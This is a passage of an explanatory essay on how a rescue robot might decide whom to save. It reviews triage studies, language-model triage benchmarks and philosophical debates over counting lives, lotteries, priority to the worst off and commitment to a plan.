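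Teams took an average of 10 seconds per casualty with the new tool, compared with 40 for the older one used alone, and were about as accurate. Treating all 11 casualties who urgently needed it took 23 minutes with the older tool and never more than seven with the new one. Only one team used the older tool alone, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it is large enough to be convincing.

The new tool also addresses a mistake people made with measurements. After the Paris attacks, an analysis found that medics had typically under-triaged people with penetrating wounds to the trunk and often over-triaged those with external bleeding that pressure could stop. Someone with a hidden internal bleed may have normal vital signs for a while. A robot that relied on the same signs would make the same mistake with every such casualty.

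People using the same protocol can differ in accuracy. When each service worked alone with the new tool, the ambulance teams were right about 86.5% and 89.2% of casualties, while the police and fire teams got between 70.3% and 78.4% right. Park and colleagues describe the performance of medical and non-medical responders as similar, but training or experience with real patients may still help people apply a very simple rule.

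Medics also depart from protocols. Ambulance crews were slightly slower with the new tool than the other services were, and Park and colleagues suggest the crews may have added their own clinical judgement to the questions. In *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance*, 18 of 282 responders did not effectively give even the simple opening commands to walk or wave, although only about a third of the participants were trained in the SALT protocol.

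Medics are sometimes right to depart from triage rules. British inquests raised the concern that medics using triage tools often declare people dead because they aren't breathing, with little time to consider whether treatment could save them. If a medic has enough help, trying to resuscitate such a person may be sensible. A robot would need an explicit exception for this and a way to tell how much help is available.

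*Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* notes that even experienced trauma physicians can be unreliable in a mass-casualty incident. In that exercise, hospital staff triaged 75.4% of casualties correctly. The paper also reports that triage took an average of 147 seconds per patient after the 2016 attack in Nice, much longer than in the British drill, though the staff in Nice may have been doing more for each patient. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a 2025 update of a clinical guideline, cites evidence that memory aids can help.

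Tiredness probably makes people's choices worse, but the evidence is weak. In *Profile and triage validity of trauma patients triaged green*, researchers re-sorted 4,135 patients whom staff at an Indian hospital had put in the least urgent category. By the researchers' scale, staff had under-triaged 67.6% of morning arrivals, 75.2% of afternoon arrivals and 76.7% of night arrivals. Night-time fatigue can't explain most of this increase, because most of it had already happened by the afternoon. Different kinds of patients may also arrive at different hours.

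### Bratman on sticking to a decision

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman offers an explanation of why people stick to a plan instead of reconsidering it at every moment. He argues that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to fetch B has settled whom to fetch and can work out how. The intention also rules out anything that conflicts with it, such as driving to A first, so there is less to think about.

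Bratman believes that people need to stick to plans because their time and knowledge are limited. Someone who kept reconsidering would have less time to act, and nobody could rely on them. People do reconsider when something important changes, but they usually don't calculate whether reconsidering is worthwhile, since that would take time too. They rely on habits instead, which Bratman judges by how well they serve a person in the long run.

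Winfield's robot, which turned back and forth between two people, had no intentions in this sense. Bratman's theory also covers the robot's situation, since someone with two equally good options can simply choose one and then plan around that choice.

Bratman accepts the objection that deciding to do something can't make it a better thing to do. If it could, people could give themselves reasons to do foolish things just by deciding to do them. Commitment is valuable because of what it saves and makes possible, but that doesn't justify a plan that was bad from the start. A robot on its way to A should count the distance it has already covered in A's favour, but not its earlier choice.

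Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for computer programs in 1988. The program filters out options that conflict with its existing plans, but an override lets it consider those that are important enough. The commitment rule in the previous section works in much the same way.

The fire officers' expectations could help designers set the override. In a fire at a plastics factory, one officer knew that if his hoses were reaching the source, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. He stuck to his plan long enough to test it, and when the smoke didn't turn whitish, he concluded that the fire was further inside. A rescue robot could similarly leave for B with a list of what it should find on the way and by when.

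### Can good judgement be written down as rules?

Another philosopher, John McDowell, doubts that anyone could write a complete set of rules for acting well. He argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully someone states their moral outlook as rules, applying the rules mechanically will seem wrong to them in some cases. They needn't have changed their mind, since the rules may never have captured what they knew. He thinks a good person sees what matters in a situation rather than deriving it from a formula.

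The fire officers are a similar case, although their skill was mostly practical rather than moral. "If firefighters are in danger, get them out" is a good rule, but Klein and colleagues call it useless to anyone who can't tell when firefighters are in danger. At the plastics factory, the officer went up to the roof, felt that it was spongy and ordered his crew off. Every roof can feel spongy to a beginner, and the officer could not have explained the difference to one in words.

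If McDowell is right, a robot that perfectly follows a fixed list of rules will still sometimes act wrongly. The smoke, the roof and the unconscious casualty who might still respond to treatment would each need another exception, and no list would be complete.

The triage studies still give a good reason to use rules. Unaided judgement varies, and a rule that is wrong in some cases may still be wrong less often than the people who would otherwise decide. Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) add in *Syn-STARTS* that START limits the influence of social and cultural bias because it relies on a few objective checks. McDowell could accept this, since he describes a person of excellent judgement, not the average responder after a long shift. But a robot inside a building without radio contact cannot consult such a person.

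His argument also applies less directly to software that learns from examples instead of following written rules. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared the British health service's rule-based online symptom checker, NHS 111, with two language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. The symptom checker missed one of five emergencies, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye, and advised a call with a nurse. Both language models sent the patient to the emergency department. They also rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was, but the symptom checker did not. One example of each error proves very little, but the two examples show how the methods can fail differently.

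With learned judgement, nobody can look up the reasons for a choice in a list of rules, and the proofs described in the previous section become much harder.

### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the idea that moral judgement can't be written down in an argument against autonomous weapons. They also had a second argument, which would apply even if a machine always made the right choice. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains that they were dissatisfied with objections that depend on the faults of present technology, because engineers might fix those faults. Their second argument goes roughly as follows:

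1. Someone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must have something like a belief or a desire, or must take a fact to count in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes, so they can't act for reasons at all.
4. There is therefore something wrong with letting a machine decide whom to kill, however good its decisions are.

Purves and his colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but isn't moved by moral reasons. Many people would be uneasy about sending such a soldier to fight, even if he never did anything wrong. Purves and his colleagues think other considerations could outweigh this objection to autonomous weapons, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than people.

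Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, maintains that the argument is unsound. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) places morality in the whole system, including its people, and points out that near-future robots get their goals from us. On this view, the right reasons can be those of the people who designed the robot and sent it out. This reply is stronger if those people thought about the kind of choice the robot would face. Nobody's reasons lie behind a rescue order that depends on an accident of the code, as in the Bergen program that helped whoever came last in its list.

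*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* sets a lower standard, that a military robot should do better than the average human soldier. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, who include two of the three original philosophers, have since acknowledged in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a soldier dies by a machine's decision or a person's.

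Others would question whether machines must stay indifferent to reasons. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, argues that a useful military robot would have to respond appropriately when people blame it for an error. Such a robot would at least behave as if reasons mattered to it, though Purves and his colleagues could reply that behaving that way isn't enough.

The argument is weaker for rescue. A stretcher robot isn't deciding to kill anyone, and a casualty may care much more about getting out alive than about why the robot came. It would be strange for B to prefer a well-meaning rescuer with a 0.4 chance of success to an indifferent machine with a 0.8 chance. The person left behind may see it differently, and if A dies, A's family may want to know that A's life counted in the decision. They wouldn't learn that from hearing only that the program put A last.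 The designers could give them a reason, even if the robot did not have it in mind, by explaining that the robot gave A's survival the same weight as anyone else's and went first where it could save the most people.

### Language models on triage cases

Language models make it possible to test a program on the same written cases as people. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a 2025 review of 30 studies, found triage accuracies from 66.5% to 98% for the best model in each study. Results since then have been just as mixed:

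- In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (2025), ChatGPT agreed with emergency physicians in 85.6% of cases.
- In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026), ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians about 76.1% of children, nurses about 53.1% and another model, Grok 3, about 47.0%.
- *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) ran seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The two best agreed with the physicians' ratings in 61.7% of cases.

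All three measure agreement with physicians, who are sometimes wrong, so a model that disagrees may be right. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* examined this using real conversations from an emergency department. In 62 cases, the three best models agreed with each other but not with the nurse. The models were wrong in 58 of these cases and the nurse in four. The models often rated minor injuries as urgent because somebody had mentioned pain or bleeding. Taking a vote among them would not have helped, since all three made the same mistakes.

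In *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025) tested six models on cases from mass-casualty incidents. Most did better than random guessing, but the models' accuracy fell when their instructions included ethical principles or were written to mislead them. Adding a statement of values to a robot's instructions may therefore not improve its choices.

Hagiwara and colleagues used a language model to write 2,000 more START cases. Three doctors could not tell a sample of them from cases written by experts. Each of the six models the team tested had its own pattern of errors, and two did worse when the mix of categories changed. A model that scores well on a set with few dying patients may therefore do worse in a disaster with many.

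One of these cases describes a 27-year-old woman with a severe head injury after a car crash. She breathes 32 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and is confused. Her breathing rate alone makes her red under START, so a program of a few lines could sort her correctly, and the researchers used such a program to check the answers. The written case leaves out the hard part for a robot, which is finding her under the dashboard and counting her breaths.

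Written cases usually leave out several other things:

- **Irrelevant information.** Goldbaum (2026), in *Trauma triage is challenging*, describes research at the University at Buffalo on hurried calls from ambulance crews to hospitals. According to HospiMedica's *AI Analysis of EMS Calls Aids Pediatric Trauma Decision-Making*, more than 98% of the words in these calls were not medical. The language model in that study cut the transcripts by about 80% and recommended how far to mobilise the trauma team, and a physician could overrule it.
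- **Other casualties.** Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are static and independent of each other. Nobody gets worse while the model answers, and helping one person never delays help for another. A model could sort A, B and C perfectly and still have no idea whom to fetch first.
- **The work of the person who wrote the case.** *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) discusses a test in which a model made better diagnoses than senior physicians on real emergency cases. The model worked from text that clinicians had already selected and cleaned up.

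The same paper cites a study in which people who used language models did no better than people without them, so a model's score doesn't necessarily predict how well a team that relies on it will perform. Researchers have known about this gap for some time. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests use simulated or selected cases, and set out to use real ones. But in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) still used written cases, 50 in total, to test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

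### People and programmed rules compared

The table compares experienced people with a robot that follows rules its designers wrote. Language models fit neither column well. They don't get tired, but they can give different answers to the same question, and their stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. Designers can also tune software to one person's priorities, but it may then copy that person's mistakes too.

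| | People | Programmed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | They often decide in under a minute, and can sort a casualty in about 10 seconds with a simple tool | The robot can apply a simple rule almost instantly, but may need much longer to get the facts |
| Consistency | Teams with the same tool got between 70% and 89% of casualties right | The same input gives the same answer, including the same mistake |
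| Unforeseen cases | They can notice that something is wrong and improvise, though some stick to the procedure anyway | The robot applies the rule regardless, unless its designers added a check |
| Commitment | They usually carry on until something unexpected happens | The robot may keep switching unless it has a commitment rule |
| Fatigue and bias | They get tired, and prejudice can affect their judgement | The robot doesn't get tired, but repeats any bias in its rules or data |
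| Ability to give reasons | They can explain themselves and answer questions, but may not know what really led them to act | The robot can record exactly which rule and figures it used, but only people can explain why the rule is a good one |

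## Which ethical theories apply, and what order of rescue does each give?

A robot that goes first where it can save the most people is following an ethical theory, even if its designers see it only as arithmetic. Philosophers have argued for nearly fifty years about whether a rescuer should count heads at all. Some of their alternatives would send the robot to A first, and others would have it draw lots. In the three-casualty example, four policies give these chances of survival:

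| Policy | A | B | C | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most: B and C, then A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Draw one of the three names for first place | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| Toss a coin between A first and B and C first | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Raise the lowest chance: A, then B and C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

If the robot draws A's name, it fetches A first. If it draws B or C, it fetches both before A, since it can bring them out by minute 20. A therefore goes first one time in three, which gives A a third of 0.3, or 0.1.

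### Saving the most

The argument for fetching B and C first is that each person's survival matters equally, so it is better if more people survive, and the robot should do what is likely to have the better result. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total wellbeing they produce, usually accept this argument, as do many people who reject utilitarianism.

Critics object to adding up the gains of different people, because B's survival does nothing to make up for A's death and nobody experiences the total of 1.6. Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, traces this objection to John Rawls, who complained that utilitarians don't take the distinction between persons seriously, and to Thomas Nagel, who compared people's claims in pairs instead of adding them.

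Comparing people in pairs also favours B and C in the three-casualty example. Fetching A first lowers B's and C's chances of survival by 0.4 each, while fetching B and C first lowers A's by only 0.3. To isolate the dispute over numbers, suppose that every casualty has a 0.8 chance of survival if brought out by minute 20 and no chance after that. The trips take as long as before, so the robot can get either A or the other two out in time.

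| Policy in this equal-chance variant | A | B | C | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the larger group | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Hold a lottery weighted by group size | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.33 |
| Toss a coin between the groups | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Over 100 such rescues, the robot would save about 160 people by always going to the larger group, 133 with the weighted lottery and 120 with the coin. But if it always went to the larger group, nobody in A's position would survive, compared with about 27 people with the weighted lottery and 40 with the coin.

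### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that there is any duty to save the larger group just because it is larger. In his example, someone has a small supply of a life-saving drug. One man, David, needs all of it to survive, while five other people need a fifth each. Part of the argument goes like this:

1. If the drug belonged to David, he could use it to save himself without wronging anybody.
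2. If David may save himself, someone else who owns the drug may take his side and save him.
3. Therefore nobody has a duty to save the five, unless they have a special obligation such as a contract.

Taurek also rejects the claim that five deaths are worse than one, asking for whom they would be worse. They would be worse for each of the five, but David's death would be worse for David, and none of the five loses more because the other four die too. If six equally valuable objects were in a fire, Taurek would save five rather than one because he would care about their total value. But he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose. If he had no special concern for any of the six people, he would toss a coin, even if the choice were between 50 people and one.

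The argument from David's own choice is hard to apply to a robot. A robot has no life of its own to save and no friends to prefer, so it lacks the reasons that let David, or David's friend, favor David in Taurek's account. Taurek's view of an impartial rescuer fits a robot much better. Under that view, the robot would toss a coin in the equal-chance variant.

### Parfit's answer

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David may put himself first because the life at stake is his own, a permission that third parties don't share. If they did share such permissions, a rescuer could save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life, because the first stranger might be allowed to keep the arm if the choice were his. Taurek accepts this conclusion, but it would be a disastrous rule for triage, since a robot could then treat a crushed hand while someone nearby bled to death.

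Parfit's argument for adding up losses starts with a single life. Someone might reasonably decide that 50 minor headaches would be worse than one migraine, so they understand what a sum of suffering is. The idea means the same if 50 different people have one headache each. There can be more suffering even if no one person feels all of it. If the extra suffering didn't matter morally, a million people in pain would be no worse than one, and very few people believe that.

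Taurek thinks equal concern means giving each person an equal chance. Parfit thinks it means giving each person's survival equal weight: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He grants some case for flipping a coin, since only that would give David and the five the same chance, but thinks the lives at stake outweigh it.

This doesn't refute Taurek, who could still insist on equal chances. But Otsuka argues against a more moderate position, which allows a rescuer to compare losses in pairs but never to add them. Suppose four people can't move any of their limbs, and there are three pills. Three of the people would each regain both arms from one pill and gain nothing from more. The fourth would regain one limb per pill.

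Moving a pill from the fourth person to one of the others means that the fourth regains one limb fewer and the other person regains two. Someone who compares losses in pairs will therefore prefer to move each pill in turn, until the three others have one each. But if they compare that result directly with giving all three pills to the fourth person, they will prefer to give the pills back, because the fourth would regain three limbs and nobody else could regain more than two. So their preferences form a cycle. A robot with such preferences could keep changing its plan, as the Bristol robot did, although for a different reason. Taurek can avoid the cycle because he doesn't think rescuers must prevent the greater of two losses, but he then faces the case of the arm and the life again.

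### Can one more person break a tie?

Thomas Scanlon and Frances Kamm want to save the larger group without adding up anyone's losses. Scanlon is a contractualist, meaning that he tests principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Their argument, which Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, quotes and then criticises, works like this in the equal-chance variant:

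1. If only A needed help, the robot would have to save A.
2. If B also needed help and the robot could save only one of them, their claims would balance, and it could save either.
3. Now C turns up beside B. If the robot still tosses a coin between the two sides, it decides exactly as it would have done without C.
4. C could reasonably object to this. C's claim should count as much as anyone's, so it must at least break the tie.

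Doggett replies that C does make a difference under Taurek's view, because a rescuer who goes to B must also save C. He then adds a fourth person, Diane, to the larger side. Under Scanlon and Kamm's own view, the rescuer would already go there, so Diane changes only who gets into the boat. If that difference is enough to count Diane fairly, the same kind of difference should be enough to count C fairly under Taurek's view.

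The argument now rests on the claim that C ought to tip the balance, and Doggett points out that this assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. *Can contractualism really avoid aggregation?*, an Edinburgh thesis, also finds that Scanlon's case either adds up claims after all or has other significant drawbacks. Many readers will still feel that C's arrival should matter, but a designer who relies on that feeling should probably admit that the robot is counting people.

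### Broome on fairness

John Broome distinguishes what would be fair from what a rescuer should do all things considered, two questions that Taurek treats as one. For Broome, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, so if A, B and C have equal claims, they should get equal amounts of the good. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his surprising conclusion that equal shares are perfectly fair even if everyone gets nothing. A robot that stayed outside and let all three die would be perfectly fair in this sense.

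Broome doesn't recommend this, since a fair result can be a terrible one. When a good can't be divided, he thinks a lottery is the next fairest option, because an equal chance gives people what he calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claims. *Playing Dice with Morality* (Doucet, 2013) reports that Broome agrees with Taurek that fairness favours tossing a coin between groups of different sizes. But he thinks the rescuer should save the larger group, because the extra lives outweigh the unfairness.

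This lets designers state how many expected survivors a lottery gives up for the chance it gives A. In the equal-chance variant, tossing a coin gives A a 0.4 chance and reduces expected survivors by 0.4. In the original example, it gives A only a 0.15 chance and reduces expected survivors by 0.25. The loss for each full unit of chance is therefore about 1.7 expected survivors in the original, compared with 1 in the variant. Someone who thinks the coin toss is worth the loss in the variant could consistently refuse it in the original.

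Rob Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, rejects Taurek's view that numbers don't count, but he suggests that tossing a coin could be right when choosing between a group of 1,000,000 and one of 1,000,001. A robot that usually chooses between one person and two will never face such a small relative difference.

Some critics dispute Broome's idea of fairness. Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, finds it odd to call saving nobody the fairest option, and thinks fairness requires giving people as much as possible as well as equal consideration. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that a rescuer should first achieve as much fairness as possible in the outcome, and only then consider the fairness a lottery provides. Others object that nobody could measure the strength of claims well enough to set the odds. Sharadin argues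 that this objection does not undermine Broome's account, but it would still be a practical problem for a robot that has to turn each claim into a number.

### One ticket for each person

In *The individualist lottery* (2004), Jens Timmermann proposes a compromise between tossing a coin and always saving the larger group. The rescuer draws one person's name, goes to that person, and then saves everyone else who can be saved along with them. If A is alone, B and C are together, and each name is equally likely to be drawn, the robot has a two-in-three chance of going to the pair and a one-in-three chance of going to A. Each additional person improves their group's odds, but the smaller group still has a chance, and Timmermann thinks it would be unfair to deny it one.

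Iwao Hirose objects, in *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007), that a rescuer should distribute the good of being saved, not the chance of it. Saunders reports Hirose's example of two hungry people and two loaves. Tossing a coin for both loaves would give each person an equal chance, but giving them one loaf each would clearly be fairer. Saunders agrees about the loaves but replies that a lottery may still be the fairest method when the good can't be divided, as in a rescue.

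Hirose also considers a reversed lottery, in which the robot draws the name of someone to leave behind. If it draws B or C, it must leave both, because they are in the same group. A would then have a two-in-three chance of being saved, and the larger group only one in three, which nobody wants. Supporters of the lottery would need to explain why the robot should draw whom to save instead of whom to leave.

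Saunders answers by separating B from C until the draw is over:

1. The robot draws one name to lose. If it is A, there is no conflict left, and the robot saves B and C.
2. If it is B, the robot draws again between A and C. If it is C, the robot draws again between A and B.
3. If A wins the extra draw, the robot saves A.
4. If B or C wins it, the robot saves both of them, because bringing the other one too does A no harm.

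A wins in one case in three and the pair in two cases in three, as with Timmermann's tickets. A robot doesn't need to hold all these draws, since Saunders uses them only to justify the weighted odds. He lets the robot bring the extra person because saving two people is better than saving one. That reason might seem to support saving the pair without any draw, but Saunders answers that the rescuer also owes each individual a chance.

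Adams argues in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* that the weighted lottery itself fails to show equal moral respect to everyone. Doucet objects on more practical grounds that the lottery requires a rescuer to know how many people are in each group, which is often almost impossible. A robot that goes to the larger group needs to know only which group that is. If it instead runs a weighted lottery between a single casualty and a group behind a wall, it has to know whether the group has two people or three, because that determines whether the odds favour the group by two to one or three to one.

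Drawing the ticket itself is easy for a robot, which can pick a random number instantly and keep a record for investigators to check. It should draw only once, for the reasons given earlier.

### Would the casualties have agreed beforehand?

Taurek accepts that some rescuers may have to save the larger number instead of tossing a coin. He imagines a volcanic island with many people at the north end and a handful in the south, and a Coast Guard captain halfway between them with the only ship. The captain may well have a duty to go north, because the ship isn't his own. The islanders share it, so he must follow a policy they could all have agreed on. If none of them knew where they would be during an eruption, each would choose a policy of saving the larger number, because it would give them the best chance of being rescued.

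A robot that belongs to a city's fire service is in much the same position as the ship. Suppose the three people in the equal-chance variant don't know beforehand which of them will be A. Each then has a 0.53 chance of survival if the robot goes to the larger group, 0.44 if it uses a weighted lottery and 0.4 if it flips a coin. So even the leading opponent of counting heads would accept that such a robot may go to B and C, because all three could have agreed to it. He would still deny that A's death is a lesser loss.

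Saunders uses similar figures to explain why Scanlon rejects lotteries. Five people are on a ship when it breaks up, and by chance four end up in a lifeboat and one in the water. Before the ship broke up, each person had an 80% chance of being rescued if the rescuer would go to the larger group, but only 68% if the rescuer would hold a weighted lottery. Who ends up alone is already a matter of chance, so adding a lottery would only lower everyone's initial chance of rescue.

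But some people know that they will always be in the smaller group. Taurek describes islanders who live in the south, and Saunders describes a fisherman who always goes to sea alone. A night technician who works in a building's basement might be in the same position. In the equal-chance variant, this technician knows in advance that a policy of going to the larger group gives them no chance of rescue.

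Taurek thinks the southerners could fairly demand an equal chance, a lower contribution or some other benefit in return. Parfit would have the majority pay the minority's share of the rescue service. An employer could do something similar for the technician, such as building a shelter in the basement or keeping a second robot there. Either would protect the technician without making B and C worse off in the emergency.

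Saunders adds that the same fisherman may be in the larger group when a building burns or medicine runs short, so a general policy of saving the most people could still be good for him across all of a society's emergencies. This argument is stronger for a city's robot, which may serve people in many situations, than for a robot that stays in one mine, where the same few workers are always farthest in.

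### Priority to the worst off

Another theory gives priority to whoever is worst off. In its strictest form, maximin, the robot should make the worst-off person as well off as possible. If this is measured by chance of survival, the robot should fetch A first, since every other order leaves A with no chance. In the equal-chance variant, every fixed plan leaves somebody with no chance, so maximin favours Taurek's coin, which gives everyone a 0.4 chance of survival.

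The cost can become absurd. If A's chance were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the strict rule would still send the robot to A first, although B and C would lose 0.4 each. A defender can reply by giving A's survival extra weight instead of absolute priority. If it counts *w* times as much as anyone else's, A should go first when

0.3 × *w* + 0.8 > 1.6

which means that *w* must be greater than about 2.7. With a chance of 0.01, it would have to be greater than 80. This version is more reasonable, but someone has to choose *w*, and a robot can't discover it by measuring anything.

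Parfit thinks that someone who gives priority to the worst off must look at whole lives. To show why, he imagines that many people were in agony yesterday, while one person had only a minor pain. A rescuer can now spare that one person a day of agony or spare each of the others a day of minor pain. The one person would be worst off today, but over both days would have suffered no more than the others.

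Priority to the worst off can put B ahead of A, even though A is the worst hurt. If A is 75 and B is 20, B would have had by far the shorter life if both died. If all three casualties are the same age and have had similar lives, each would lose about as much by dying. Priority to the worst off would then give A a special claim only if a low chance of survival is itself a misfortune, separate from death. Some people think it is, but Hirose's claim that rescuers should distribute rescues and not chances suggests otherwise.

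### Eight principles for scarce treatment

Doctors face similar choices when there aren't enough organs, vaccines or beds. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel, The Lancet, 2009) surveys eight simple principles. The table applies them to the three-casualty example.

| Principle | Whom the robot fetches first | What it needs to know |
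|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Whoever it draws | Who is there |
| First come, first served | Whoever it finds first, probably B or C | The order in which it found them |
| Sickest first | A | Who is worst hurt |
| Youngest first | The youngest | Their ages |
| Most lives saved | B or C | Survival chances and travel times |
| Best prognosis, in years of life | B or C, if all are about the same age | Survival chances, ages and general health |
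| Usefulness | Anyone who could help save others | Their skills, and whether they are fit to use them |
| Reciprocity | Anyone society owes a debt, such as a volunteer hurt while helping | What they did before |

Persad and his colleagues argue that none of the eight is enough by itself. They reject "sickest first" because it ignores how much good the treatment will do, and "first come, first served" because it favours people with money and connections. They recommend the complete lives system, which combines age, prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses a lottery to choose between people who are otherwise roughly equal. They would give priority for usefulness only during public health emergencies, to people whose work helps to save others.

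Combining principles avoids the worst results of each but leaves people with more to decide. The complete lives system doesn't fix exact weights, and doctors can discuss them case by case. A robot cut off from its operators needs the weights before it goes in. If everyone counts equally and the robot doesn't know people's ages, most of the system reduces to saving the most people and drawing lots in a tie.

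### May age or rank count?

The complete lives system favours adolescents and young adults over both infants and old people. The usual objection is that this discriminates by age. Persad and his colleagues reply that age differs from race or sex because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so an old person has already had the years that a young person would lose.

Someone may accept this reply in a hospital and still not want a robot to act on it. Hospital staff can check a patient's age in records or ask a relative, but a robot may have to estimate it from a face covered in dust. The survivors would also learn that a machine had ranked them by how old they looked.

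Taurek considers a policy that gives researchers, managers and people with an IQ over 120 the first places on the evacuation ship. He says it plainly fails to show equal concern for everyone, and he thinks a policy of saving the larger number can fail a known minority in the same way. Most people would see a difference between the two policies. The policy of saving the larger number sends the ship to the larger group because more people need it there, and it doesn't rank anyone's life below a manager's.

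Military or professional rank could matter indirectly if it meant the person would save others. Suppose A is a surgeon. Fetching A first reduces the expected number of survivors by 0.5, and A has only a 0.3 chance of living. To make up for that, the surgeon would have to save at least 1.7 more people on average after surviving. Someone as badly hurt as A is very unlikely to operate on anybody that day. A medic with a broken ankle would be a better candidate, but a robot would need a reliable way to identify one. In war, the law allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, as the next section explains.

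### Lives or years of life?

If the robot counted years of life instead of lives, the order could change. Suppose everyone who survives lives to 80. If A is 20 and B and C are both 68, fetching A first gives 18 expected years of life for A and 4.8 each for B and C, or 27.6 in total. Fetching B and C first gives 19.2. The robot would fetch A first, although this reduces the expected number of survivors from 1.6 to 1.1.

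A should go first whenever A has more than about 2.7 times as many years left as B and C. The threshold is the same as for the extra weight *w*, because years of life are another reason to give A's survival more weight. In the equal-chance variant, twice as many years would be enough for a tie.

Such a rule depends heavily on guesses about age. If A is 35 and B and C are 60, A has 45 years left and they have 20 each. The ratio is 2.25, so the robot rescues B and C first. If it judges from A's face that A is 25, the ratio becomes 2.75 and it rescues A first. That ten-year error would reverse the order and lower the expected number of survivors by 0.5.

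The rule also faces the moral objection that it would penalise people for a disadvantage they already have, since people who are poor, disabled or chronically ill often have fewer years left. Supporters can answer that a longer life is worth more to the person who lives it. They could limit the damage by using years only to choose between plans that save the same number of people, so that the robot never gives up a likely survivor for someone else's extra years. Even then, a lottery would settle the tie without the robot having to guess anyone's age.

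### Are people who are easy to find favoured?

All the theories above assume that the rescuer knows who needs help. A robot can choose only among the people it has found, and it is more likely to find those who can shout, lie in the open or carry a working phone. If it helps people in the order it finds them, these people will also get help sooner.

Discussing a dispute over school places in Brighton and Hove, Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that an artificial lottery can be better than a natural one if people suspect that the natural one is biased. This argument applies well to detection, which one could call a natural lottery, because its bias is predictable. An unconscious casualty can't call out, and a person without money may not have a phone.

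Suppose a robot has time to save only one of two people, who are equally badly hurt and would each survive if rescued. One can shout, and the robot's sensors find that person in 90% of cases. The other is unconscious, and the sensors find that person in 60% of cases, independently of the first. If the robot finds only one person, it saves that one, and if it finds both, it tosses a fair coin. The person who can shout survives in 63% of cases and the unconscious person in 33%, so even with a fair coin, the procedure gives one nearly twice the other's chance.

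The robot could make up for this by choosing the unconscious person in about 78% of the cases where it finds both. Each person would then have a 48% chance of rescue, and the robot would save as many people as before. These figures are invented, and designers would need good measurements of how often the sensors miss each kind of casualty. The person who can shout might also object to having worse odds when the robot finds both. One reply is that both had the same chance when the robot entered the building.

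Correcting the draw can't help people the robot never finds. To help them, the robot would have to search longer, which leaves less time for the people it has already found unless it can search while it drives.

### May the robot leave someone it has begun to help?

In the three-casualty example, a robot that has gone in for A rarely has a reason to change its plan. Suppose it is beside A at minute 10. If it brings A out and then fetches B and C, the expected number of survivors is 1.1. If it leaves A and drives back empty, the expected number is 0.8, because B and C still come out too late for their better odds. The choice becomes difficult only if the robot finds other people nearby whom it could save instead.

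Otsuka describes a case with the same structure. You have enough of a drug to save one of three people and are about to give it to A when you discover a herb that makes the drug sufficient to save any two. You should now save two. Even people who deny that numbers count can accept this, because saving B as well as A is better for B and worse for no one. Saunders likewise thinks it would be "fetishistic" to leave someone behind only because they lost an earlier draw, if the rescuer can now save them too.

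A robot that finds a trolley with room for two should therefore take A and one other person. Now suppose that A has to lie flat and needs the whole trolley, while two newly discovered people, D and E, could sit on it together. Each of the three has a 0.8 chance of survival if taken now and none otherwise. Saving the most people means taking D and E and leaving A behind, but someone who denies that numbers count may take A instead. Otsuka finds it surprising that such a person must save two people when A can be one of them, but may save A alone when A can't share the trolley.

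Bratman's account implies that having chosen A earlier is not in itself a reason to stay with A, but what has happened since that choice may be. Taurek accepts that a promise can create a special obligation to one person. If the robot has told A through its loudspeaker that it will bring A out, A may have stopped calling for help, or another survivor may have gone to look after someone else. Designers can avoid some of this by having the robot promise only what it is sure to do. It could say "I have found you" instead of "I will take you out."

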